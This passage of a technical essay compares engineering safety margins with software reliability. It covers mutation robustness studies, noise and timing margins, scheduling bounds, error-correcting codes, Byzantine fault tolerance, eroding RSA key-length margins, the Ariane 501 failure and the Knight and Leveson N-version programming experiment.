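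### A third of random changes pass the tests

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made cruder changes to a wider range of software. In 22 programs totalling more than 150,000 lines of code, they copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code at random, making one change per altered version. They changed both the source code and the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from it. To avoid inflating the results, they changed only code that the programs' tests actually run, and counted versions that compiled to the same instructions only once. On average, 36.8 per cent of the changed versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

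Software engineers have made random changes of this sort for decades, but to check whether a program's tests detect them. In this practice, called mutation testing, a change that survives is treated as a weakness in the tests. *Software Entropy* (2026) describes tests as locally permissive where many altered versions survive, and calls this generally undesirable.

Schulte and colleagues considered whether weak tests explained why so many changes survived. Their four small sorting routines came with tests that run every instruction, and 26.7 per cent of the changes to those routines survived. Among the off-the-shelf programs, whose tests run on average 38 per cent of the code, the figure was 43.7 per cent. Weak tests probably account for part of the overall survival rate, and about a quarter is a safer estimate. The researchers also examined 35 surviving versions of bubble sort by hand, and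 all 35 still sorted correctly. Ten had changed internal values that no longer mattered, and six did some unnecessary work. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, which the specification allowed but which might cause errors in another program that read the list.

This robustness is real, but it is not a margin. A sizeable minority of the small changes had no effect that mattered, and most of the rest broke something. The tests recorded only whether a version passed or failed, so the experiment cannot show that small changes had small effects.

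When Schulte and colleagues replaced the tests for bubble sort with a check that the program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8 per cent of the changed versions passed, compared with only about a quarter under the proper tests. More than half of the changes had therefore produced a program that ran to completion but gave the wrong answer, with no visible warning like the sagging of an overloaded beam.

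Changes to data in a running program often disappear too. The Shape of Code reports a study by Cho in which over 80 per cent of the bits flipped by radiation had no detectable effect on the program, so Ganssle's single wrong bit among hundreds of millions will usually do nothing. It also describes a study in which Langdon, Al-Subaihin and Clark added 1 to a single intermediate result in very large arithmetical expressions and tracked the effect through the later steps. In many cases, the altered calculation eventually returned to exactly the same value as the original.

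Many small errors in software have no effect because programs constantly discard information. Multiplying by zero removes an error completely, and rounding can remove a small one. If a program checks only whether a weight is above 15 kilograms, an error that turns 40 into 41 makes no difference, but an error of the same size that turns 15 into 16 sends the program down another path. Software often tolerates errors because its decisions are all-or-nothing and most errors leave the value on the same side of the threshold, whereas small errors in steel do limited harm because its strength changes gradually.

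### Abrupt failure in steel

Physical structures can fail abruptly too. Parnas's definition of an analogue system requires continuous behaviour only "within a broad operating range", and many disasters happen at the edge of that range.

A steel rod 1 metre long and 10 millimetres thick, stood on end and loaded from above, buckles at about 100 kilograms, although crushing the steel would take about 2 tonnes. Brittle materials can also fail suddenly. A crack in a plate can do no visible harm for years and then run right across it in an instant.

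Resonance is the closest physical counterpart to the dose program. Suppose a machine frame naturally vibrates 15 times a second and has very little damping (1 per cent of the amount that would just stop it from oscillating). If it is shaken 10 times a second, it moves 1.8 times as far as it would under a steady push of the same strength. The figure is 1.3 at 20 times a second, but 50 at 15. An engineer who tested the frame only at 10 and 20 would pass it. The monotonicity that makes the hammer trustworthy fails here as badly as it does in software.

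The frame and the rod show signs of trouble before they reach the danger point, whereas the dose program is still exactly right at 14.999. At 14 shakes a second, the frame already moves almost 8 times as far as it does under the steady push, so an engineer who raises the rate gradually will see the danger coming. The rod gives a similar warning if it is slightly bent to begin with, as real rods are. Its bend doubles at half the buckling load and grows tenfold at nine-tenths of it.

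Engineers can also predict these dangers. The frame's stiffness and mass determine the frequency to avoid, and the rod's stiffness, thickness and length determine the load at which it buckles, so a designer can keep an ordinary safety margin from each. Cracks are the hardest case because they may be invisible and give little warning, but engineers can still use theory to relate a crack's size to its effect. Making a crack four times as long roughly halves the stress that the plate can bear, so inspectors know what length of crack to look for.

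No comparable theory gives the position of the jumps in a program. A jump may occur at any comparison, and a large program has many thousands of comparisons, wherever the programmers happened to put them. The number 15 came from the clinic's rule, and 67,108,864 from the details of Java's sorting routine. Someone who knows the program can find such places by reading it, but only one at a time.

Many small errors in software have no effect, so the premise that small errors have large effects is false as a general rule. A more defensible version is that the size of an error doesn't limit the size of its effect, and that correct behaviour at neighbouring inputs doesn't guarantee that the next one is safe. Where somebody has proved a useful limit on how fast a program's output can change with its input, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did for several standard algorithms, engineers can reason from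 tested inputs to untested ones much as they do with steel. Without such a limit, being close to a tested input is encouraging, but nobody can say how close an input must be to be safe.

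## Digital quantities that do have margins

Engineers can treat some quantities in a digital system much like the load on a beam. They can measure the load, calculate how much the system can withstand, and pay for more capacity if the difference looks too small. Regehr's definition of margin fits these cases well. All software runs on hardware that has one such margin, in the voltages that represent 0 and 1.

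### Voltage and timing

The voltage on a wire can take any value, but the chip at the far end has to read it as a 0 or a 1. In TTL, a family of chips common in the 1970s, a chip sending a 0 puts out at most 0.4 volts, and the receiving chip accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A chip sending a 1 puts out at least 2.4 volts, and the receiver accepts anything from 2.0 upwards. The load is the electrical noise that the wire picks up on the way. The strength is the amount of noise that the receiver can tolerate, which engineers call the noise margin:

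noise margin for a 0 = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 volts

noise margin for a 1 = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 volts

If the designers expect at most 0.1 volts of noise, the factor of safety is 4.

Each chip also removes noise from the signal. If noise raises a 0 from 0.4 volts to 0.7, the receiving chip still reads a 0 and passes it on at 0.4 volts or less. A signal can therefore pick up 0.3 volts of noise on every wire and still arrive correctly after a thousand chips, whereas in a chain of analogue amplifiers the noise would build up. The separate states that Parnas and Dijkstra contrasted with continuous quantities exist only because every chip has a margin in voltage, which is itself continuous.

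Circuits have a margin in time as well. A chip reads its results on the ticks of a clock, so each result has to arrive before the next tick. If the slowest signal takes 0.8 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 1.0 nanosecond, the margin is 0.2 nanoseconds, or 25 per cent of the signal's delay. Heat and age slow the signals and reduce the margin, while a slower clock increases it. But a circuit can meet both its timing and voltage margins and still give wrong answers if a designer has put an OR gate where it needs an AND gate.

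### Processor time and memory

In 1973, C. L. Liu and James Layland worked out how busy a processor can be before a repeating task might miss its deadline. Each task needs at most C milliseconds of processor time in every period of T milliseconds, and must finish before its next period begins. The processor always runs whichever waiting task has the shortest period, interrupting any other. The load is the total share of processor time that the tasks need, and n tasks will always meet their deadlines if

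C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

The right-hand side is the guaranteed strength. It is 1 for a single task, 0.828 for two and 3 × (1.260 − 1) = 0.780 for three, and it falls towards 0.693 as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a small aircraft's computer has three tasks:

| Task | Period (ms) | Processor time needed (ms) | Share of the processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the sensors | 10 | 2 | 20% |
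| Move the rudder | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Send data to the ground | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The load is 60 per cent and the guaranteed strength 78 per cent, which gives a factor of safety of 1.3. Sending data could take almost 19 milliseconds instead of 10, or reading the sensors almost 3.8 instead of 2, and every task would still finish on time. The programmers do not need to know which of the three tasks they have underestimated, so this margin is about as close as software comes to the extra steel in a structure.

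The limit is below 100 per cent because spare time may come too late to meet a deadline. Suppose one task needs 5 milliseconds in every 10 and another needs 6 in every 14, for a total load of 93 per cent. The first task runs from 0 to 5 and starts again at 10, so the second gets only 5 milliseconds before its deadline at 14. Liu and Layland's limit allows for the worst combination of periods, and most real combinations can carry a higher load. In the aircraft, sending data could take 28 milliseconds, for a total load of 96 per cent, before a task missed its deadline.

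Space agencies routinely require spare capacity. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has asked its projects to keep half of the processor time and working memory free at the early design reviews, and 30 per cent of each at launch. Those figures are equivalent to safety factors of 2 and about 1.4. The requirement falls as the software nears completion because engineers are then measuring how much capacity it uses instead of guessing.

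Liu and Layland assumed that tasks never wait for one another, and spare time may not help when they do. In 1997 the Mars Pathfinder lander kept restarting because a high-priority task was waiting for a low-priority one to release something they shared, while medium-priority tasks kept interrupting the low-priority one. Engineers fixed the problem by changing a setting, without adding processor time. The guarantee also applies only to a single processor. With several processors, a task that finishes early can change the order in which the others run and make one of them late, so a smaller load is not always safer. Spare time also does not prevent a program from calculating the wrong rudder angle.

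### Error-correcting codes

A computer can protect stored data from stray bit flips by adding extra bits. The simplest method stores every bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111 and 0 becomes 000. If one bit flips and the computer reads 101, it takes the majority and recovers the 1. The load is the number of flipped bits in a stored word. The strength depends on the code's minimum distance d, which is the smallest number of places in which two valid words differ:

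number of errors the code can correct = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If t bits flip, the damaged word differs from the original in t places and from every other valid word in at least d − t places. The original is therefore the closest valid word if t is less than d − t. The triple code has a distance of 3 and corrects one error. A code with a distance of 5 corrects two, so it has a factor of safety of 2 if the designers expect at most one error.

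Richard Hamming's code is more efficient than the triple code. It protects an 8-bit number with only four extra bits and still has a distance of 3. Dijkstra had proved that some bits of a binary number must carry a lot of weight, but with Hamming's code the computer can correct any single flip, even in the bit worth 128. Two flips can still cause a large error, because they can make the damaged word closer to a different valid word, and the computer then "corrects" it to a wrong number without any sign of trouble. Server memory therefore often uses a code with a distance of 4, which lets the computer correct one flipped bit and detect two that it cannot repair.

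The formula counts errors within one word, so it matters how they are spread. A scratch on a disc may destroy a long run of neighbouring bits, so designers scatter the bits of each word across the surface. A code also preserves whatever data the program gives it, including a wrong balance calculated by a bank's software.

### Machines that send conflicting messages

When several computers have to agree on something, such as the order of payments, a faulty one may send different messages to different machines, which is worse than stopping. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease called this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, after an imaginary army in which some of the generals are traitors. The load here is the number of faulty machines, and tolerating f of them takes at least 3f + 1 machines in total.

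The number is easiest to explain for a network where messages can take any length of time. Out of n machines, f may never answer, so the others have to be able to act on n − f replies. But the silent machines may only be slow, in which case all f faulty ones could be among those that replied. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which outnumber the f false ones only if n is greater than 3f. With three machines and one fault, a machine may have to act on two contradictory replies without being able to tell which is false. With four machines, it can wait for three replies, of which at least two are honest.

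A system of seven machines can tolerate two faulty ones, which gives a factor of safety of 2 if the operator expects at most one. The formula holds whatever a faulty machine does, so the protection is unusually broad. However, it also assumes that no more than two machines are faulty at once, which is hard to defend when all seven run the same program. An input that triggers a fault in one will trigger it in the other six, so the load, measured as the number of faulty machines, jumps from zero to seven.

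### Key length and the attacker's load

For encryption, the strength is the amount of computing needed to break a key, and the load is the amount available to an attacker. If the attacker has no better method than trying every key, a key of k bits may take 2^k attempts, so each extra bit doubles the strength.

RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, needs longer keys because attackers have a better approach. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. For a large product N, the work of the best general published method, the number field sieve, grows roughly in proportion to

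exp( 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

An 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key, according to *New RSA number factored*. At that size, adding about 25 bits to the RSA key doubles the work needed to break it.

Cryptographers measure the load by factoring challenge numbers that RSA Security published from 1991 onwards. Nadia Heninger, a member of a team that has set several records, explains in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that the records are needed to update recommended key sizes. In February 2020 the team factored an 829-bit number. The calculation took as much work as one processor core would do in about 2,700 years. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that tens of thousands of machines shared it over a few months.

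That record stood for six and a half years and then was broken twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Early reports disagreed about whether Lu had used AI, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits Cognition's coding agent, Devin. In both cases, the agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors that would otherwise have been idle. The site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also lists an 895-bit number factored that year and attributes all three results to faster engineering, without any new mathematics.

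The formula gives a rough idea of how much these records eroded the margin. (It leaves out memory and other practical limits.)

| Key length (bits) | Work compared with the 829-bit record | Work compared with the 896-bit record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 829 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 862 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| 896 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 30 |
| 2,048 | 230 billion | 35 billion |
| 3,072 | 9 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^17 |

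In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, gave a similar figure for the 862-bit number, about three times the computation needed for the 829-bit one.

At the beginning of September, a 1,024-bit key had a factor of safety of about 200 against the public record. By the 19th it was 30, although the key had not changed. Even 30 overstates the margin, because the public record reflects what a few people did with spare machines, and a determined attacker may have far more computing power. Ivezic reports that Weis himself considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. The 2,048-bit keys in normal use still have an enormous margin against this method, and at the end of November Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*,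 found no public evidence that anyone had broken one.

If the computing power available to attackers doubled every two years, a factor of 30 would last about ten years and a factor of 35 billion about seventy. After that, attackers could break the key. In March 1999 the Netscape browser came with a 512-bit key belonging to E-Certify, a Canadian company that vouched for the identity of websites. Researchers factored another 512-bit number later that year, and in 2026 McPherrin factored E-Certify's key for fun on a desktop computer (*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*).

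Nobody relies on E-Certify's key any more, but old messages can still matter. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A key therefore has to withstand the strongest attack that will arise while the data it protects must stay secret. For a medical record, that period might be seventy years.

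### When the attack itself improves

A better method of attack can use up decades of margin at once. In September 2026, researchers described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) reports that it needs far less computing than earlier attacks. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as not very practical yet but within reach of governments. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the computing needed to forge signatures with 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

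Extra key length protects against some unforeseen discoveries. By the formula, breaking a 3,072-bit key takes about 4 million times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit one. A method a million times faster would reduce that margin as much as a million times more hardware would, and the longer key would still be harder to break than the shorter one is today.

Engineers are now relying on the margin that longer keys provide. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected methods. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), had already inferred from the US government's advice that the problem was probably with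 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA. He thought a 384-bit curve might do for the time being. Matishak and Martin report that the official guidance likewise suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to newer methods.

But this reserve is reliable only if the formula that connects length to strength is correct. Several of the newer methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic shared a new attack on some of these problems with the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using it against even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than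 2^1000 operations, so it is not a threat at present. It matters because, if designers enlarged the lattices in one particular way, their strength against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

As a simplified example, let n be the size that the designers increase, and ignore constants. If the work grows as 2^n, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2^256 to 2^512. If it grows as n^(log₂ n), the same doubling raises it only from 2^64 to 2^81. Designers who expected the first growth rate but got the second would have a small fraction of the strength they expected, even after doubling n.

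CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, which is a margin in the ordinary sense. It also encourages systems that combine methods with different mathematical foundations, since a longer key helps little if the foundation fails.

A longer key does not protect against a fault in the program that makes the keys. Between 2006 and 2008, Debian, a version of Linux, had a faulty random number generator. Somebody had removed a line of code that appeared to cause warnings, and afterwards keys differed only by a process number with 32,768 possible values. An attacker could list every key of a given type and length that a given kind of computer might produce, so a 4,096-bit key from such a machine was no harder to guess than a 15-bit one.

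### What kind of mistake each margin absorbs

These margins meet most of the conditions behind a factor of safety. Load and strength are measured on the same scale, more spending usually buys more strength, and a system that survives a given load will normally survive a smaller one. Some also give warning of failure. A server can count the memory errors it corrects, and if the count rises, the operator can replace the module before two bits flip in the same word.

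For each of these margins, designers chose a disturbance in advance and found a way to count it, whether in volts, milliseconds, flipped bits, faulty machines or computing power. The margins don't help against a wrong gate, a wrong rudder angle, a wrong balance or a broken random number generator, because these errors can occur without using up any of the reserve. A beam has the same weakness in principle, but a larger share of the mistakes people make with beams result in too much weight or too little strength, which a margin can absorb.

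Digital margins also trade off against one another. Extra bits for error correction take up memory, and a check on a doubtful value takes processor time. The engineers who built Ariane 5's guidance system had to make this kind of trade-off.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's movement and orientation, had identical hardware and software. One was in use and the other was running as a backup. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a single number in the units' software.

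The number, called the horizontal bias, came from the alignment function that the engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. On the older rocket, the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could resume a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. The horizontal bias rose with the rocket's horizontal speed. SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* explains that the program converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can go no higher than 32,767.

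The engineers had examined every operation that might cause this kind of conversion error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. The Board heard that they did not protect all seven because the project had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the unit's computer. They left out the other three, including the horizontal bias, because they believed that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

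The workload target was a safety margin, a factor of 1.25 on processor time, and a sensible precaution against missed deadlines. But to stay within it, the engineers left out a check that could have caught an excessive value. If the computers were within their target on the day, at least a fifth of their processing time was free when they shut down, but spare time could not help them handle a number that was too large. The target was only part of the cause. It limited how many variables the engineers protected, and a mistaken estimate then led them to leave unprotected the variable that grew too large.

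About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias passed the limit in the backup unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

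The belief in a large margin had been reasonable for Ariane 4. The Board found that the value could not reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory and that there was adequate room to spare. A rough estimate of the margin assumes that the value rose steadily with time. On Ariane 5 it reached the limit after about 30 seconds, and horizontal speed built up five times faster than on Ariane 4. The value on Ariane 4 would therefore have been at a fifth of the limit after 30 seconds and at about 27 per cent after 40 seconds, when the function switched off. The factor of safety was then nearly 4, or perhaps 3 if the value rose faster and faster, as it would on an accelerating rocket, and either figure would satisfy most structural engineers.

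The 16-bit number was the same on both rockets, but the load on it increased about fivefold, which is more than a factor of 3 or 4 can cover. A footbridge with ample margin for pedestrians may likewise collapse under a lorry, so this part of the failure is not peculiar to software. But a footbridge usually has a sign stating its weight limit. The unit's specification did not mention the limits that came from the way its software was written, and the Board thought that every critical device should be required to declare such limits.

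The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier tested the units in environmental conditions harsher than anyone expected on Ariane 5, so they had a proven margin against those conditions. Nobody tested them with the new rocket's trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, the engineers replaced the units with software models. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

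The overflow alone need not have destroyed the rocket, because the number was no longer needed by then. The specification required the processor to stop after any error of this kind. That rule made sense for the random hardware failures the engineers had planned for, but here it shut down two healthy units. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the engineers were afterwards to turn off the alignment function at lift-off, stop faults from shutting down the processor, and test the electronics with real trajectories.

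Four identical units would have satisfied the 3f + 1 rule for one faulty machine, but all four would have shut down within a fraction of a second. A backup with different software might have kept the rocket on course, if its programmers had not also assumed the speed of an Ariane 4.

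## The Knight and Leveson experiment

The obvious way to get a backup with different software is to have different people write it, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. N-version programming extends this idea to several teams, who separately write programs for the same specification. A computer runs all N versions on every input, and a simple routine called a voter passes on the majority output.

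The idea is older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner advised having "separate and independent computers" (people who calculated for a living) repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods. Avizienis began developing the modern method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1975, and he and L. Chen published early results in 1977 and 1978.

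If the method worked as its supporters hoped, adding versions would give software something close to the general strength it lacks. The other versions could outvote one with a wrong formula, a reversed comparison or an overflow, without anyone having to predict which error would occur. Extra versions would not protect against a mistake in the specification, because every team would copy it.

Suppose that each version fails on 1 input in 1,000. With three versions, the vote fails when at least two of them do. There are three possible pairs, and if the versions fail independently, each pair fails together on one input in a million:

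P(majority fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 0.001² = 3 in a million

With five versions, the vote would fail on about 1 input in 100 million. Adding two more would reduce that to about 1 in 29 billion, making the system about 300 times as reliable.

This calculation assumes failure independence, which means that one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. Suppose that, of the 1,000 inputs in a million on which each version fails, 10 are the same for all three. The versions share only 1 per cent of their failures, but the vote fails on about 13 inputs in a million instead of 3. Adding more versions that fail on the same 10 inputs cannot bring the figure below 10.

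Some supporters expected voting to make up for poor programs. Avizienis and John Kelly wrote in 1984 that combining versions without the usual testing might both reduce costs and increase reliability. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order. Engineers already used pairs of programs in real systems. The Airbus A310 had two for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two for its signals around Gothenburg. A pair cannot outvote a faulty program, but it can reveal a disagreement, and when the railway's two programs disagreed, the signals turned red.

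Before the Knight and Leveson experiment, nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In two earlier experiments, researchers had counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could not detect errors the versions shared.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile interceptor

John Knight ran the experiment with Nancy Leveson, who later studied the spacecraft accidents described above. They asked their students, his at the University of Virginia and hers at the University of California, Irvine, to write part of an imaginary missile defence system. The problem originally came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area, or whether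 any three fail to fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers according to rules supplied with the input.

Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, all graduate students or senior undergraduates, each wrote a version in Pascal. On average, they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 testing and correcting it. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions by electronic mail. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, which had exposed its ambiguities.

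That experiment had also shown that correct programs could appear to disagree because they rounded numbers differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student a function that compared two numbers to six significant digits, and told them to use it for all such comparisons.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all the programs. This requirement was not demanding, since a program that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests.

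Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 values: a 15 by 15 table of yes-or-no values, a list of another 15, and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson compared these with the output of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. A single wrong value or a crash counted as a failure.

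Each of the million inputs represents an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of use.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent, and the average was 702. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

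But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together (a coincident failure). On two of these inputs, eight versions failed.

Errors in the gold version are an unlikely explanation. If it had been wrong on some input, every version that was right would have appeared to fail. No more than eight versions ever disagreed with it on the same input, so at least 19 of the 27 would have had to make the same error.

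### How many coincident failures chance would produce

Independent programs also fail together now and then, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. They took each version's observed failure rate as its probability of failure, p₁ to p₂₇. If the versions are independent, the probabilities for a single input are:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) = 0.981165

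P(exactly one fails) = P(no version fails) × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)] = 0.018708

P(two or more fail) = 1 − 0.981165 − 0.018708 = 0.000127

Each term in the second line swaps one version's probability of success for its probability of failure.

Over a million inputs, the last probability gives about 127 coincident failures. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.000127 × 0.999873), or about 11.3. The statistic z counts how many standard deviations separate the observed number from the expected one:

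z = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3 ≈ 100

Knight and Leveson report a test statistic of 100.51, while the value calculated from their table of failures is 100.2. The difference does not matter, because any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

But with a million inputs, even a slight dependence between the versions could have produced a significant z, so the size of the effect matters more. The next table compares the observed counts with those expected under independence.

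| Versions that failed on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| 1 | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| 2 | 126 | 551 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 343 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 242 |
| 5 to 8 | almost 0 | 119 |

Exactly two versions failed on the same input about four times as often as they would have if failures were independent. The excess was more striking for larger groups. Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the million inputs, although independence would make even one such input unlikely.

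Some pairs of programs had strongly correlated failures. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely have had none in common. A group of three that included both would have failed the vote at least 323 times whatever the third program did, so it would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone.

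### What voting was worth

This was an extreme pair, and most groups did better. There are 2,925 ways to choose three programs out of 27. An input on which only two programs fail makes the vote fail in 25 of those groups, the ones that contain both. An input on which eight programs fail makes the vote fail in 588. Adding up these counts for all 1,255 inputs and dividing by 2,925 gives an average of about 37 failures per million for a group of three. Knight and Leveson reported the same result in their 1990 reply to their critics, rounded to 0.00004 for groups of three against 0.0007 for single versions.

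Voting therefore made the system about 19 times as reliable as an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been about 640 times as reliable, with roughly one failure per million. An engineer who trusted the formula would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

Eight of the 27 programs failed less often alone than the average voting group of three. Nobody could have identified those eight in advance with only 200 tests, which is a fair argument for voting. But the result also suggests that the money for two extra versions might sometimes be better spent on improving one.

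### The same mistakes at two universities

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the versions, and about half of these faults involved two or more versions. The number of faults in a version poorly predicted how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22, which failed most often, had only three.

Some of the faults were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory, and the program failed 607 times. Another typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, so the program used the height of the wrong point. That program failed on only 1,297 inputs in a million, which surprised Knight and Leveson, though it fits the later experiments in which many deliberate errors had no visible effect.

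The shared faults were subtler. Several of the conditions required the program to compare two angles, and four students compared their cosines instead. In exact arithmetic this works, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But cosines hardly change near 0 and 180 degrees. The cosines of 179.98 and 179.99 degrees are −0.99999994 and −0.99999998, which both round to −1 at six significant digits. A test of whether 179.98 degrees is less than 179.99 should therefore return true, but it returns false if the program compares the rounded cosines, because they are equal.

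This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programs can evidently contain the same fault and still fail on different inputs.

Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle they form is 180 degrees if measured at the middle point and 0 if measured at either end. A program that uses the angle to recognise a straight line has to check for both values, but at least two students checked for only one. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases.

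Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of how computers handle numbers, and the other fault to an incomplete analysis of the geometry. They did not blame the specification for either. The students did not seem to have copied from their classmates, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

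### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded that, for this particular problem, the assumption that programs fail independently was false, and that calculations that relied on it might be too optimistic. They wrote that the result might or might not extend to other programs and called for further experiments.

Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still reach a required level of reliability if engineers used more versions and allowed for coincident failures when deciding how many. In the manuscript, they recommended putting off its use in crucial systems until there was more evidence. In the journal version, they restricted this advice to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed that the versions would fail independently.

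Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, whereas real control systems may run to millions. They still thought the problem was realistic, because few projects could afford to write a whole system three times and most would duplicate only the most critical parts.

### The dispute with UCLA

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment for years, and most of these critics came from Avizienis's group at UCLA. Avizienis wrote that its results measured only the quality of a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". He also objected to the word "experiment", because it implied that others could repeat the procedure. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) answered these and other complaints.

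The complaint about repeatability is the easiest to dismiss. The 1986 paper includes the full specification, and Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes a repetition of the experiment with programs that AI wrote from it.

The complaint about students is more reasonable, since professional programmers might have made different mistakes, or fewer. But the UCLA experiments had used students too. Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu pointed out that their students had worked in pairs, for pay, during a 12-week summer period without classes. Knight and Leveson replied that they could not see how any of this would make similar errors less likely. They also reported that one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, and that faults in this participant's program caused failures that correlated with those in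 the program of a Virginia student with no such experience. This single case does not show how professionals would have done as a group.

Avizienis also argued that N-version programming is a strict process and that Knight and Leveson had not followed it. In his version, programming teams may not communicate with one another. They send their questions in writing to a coordinating team, which keeps a record so it can later trace any "fault leak" from one team to another. Knight and Leveson answered that they had used the same arrangements. Some of their programmers also worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know of one another.

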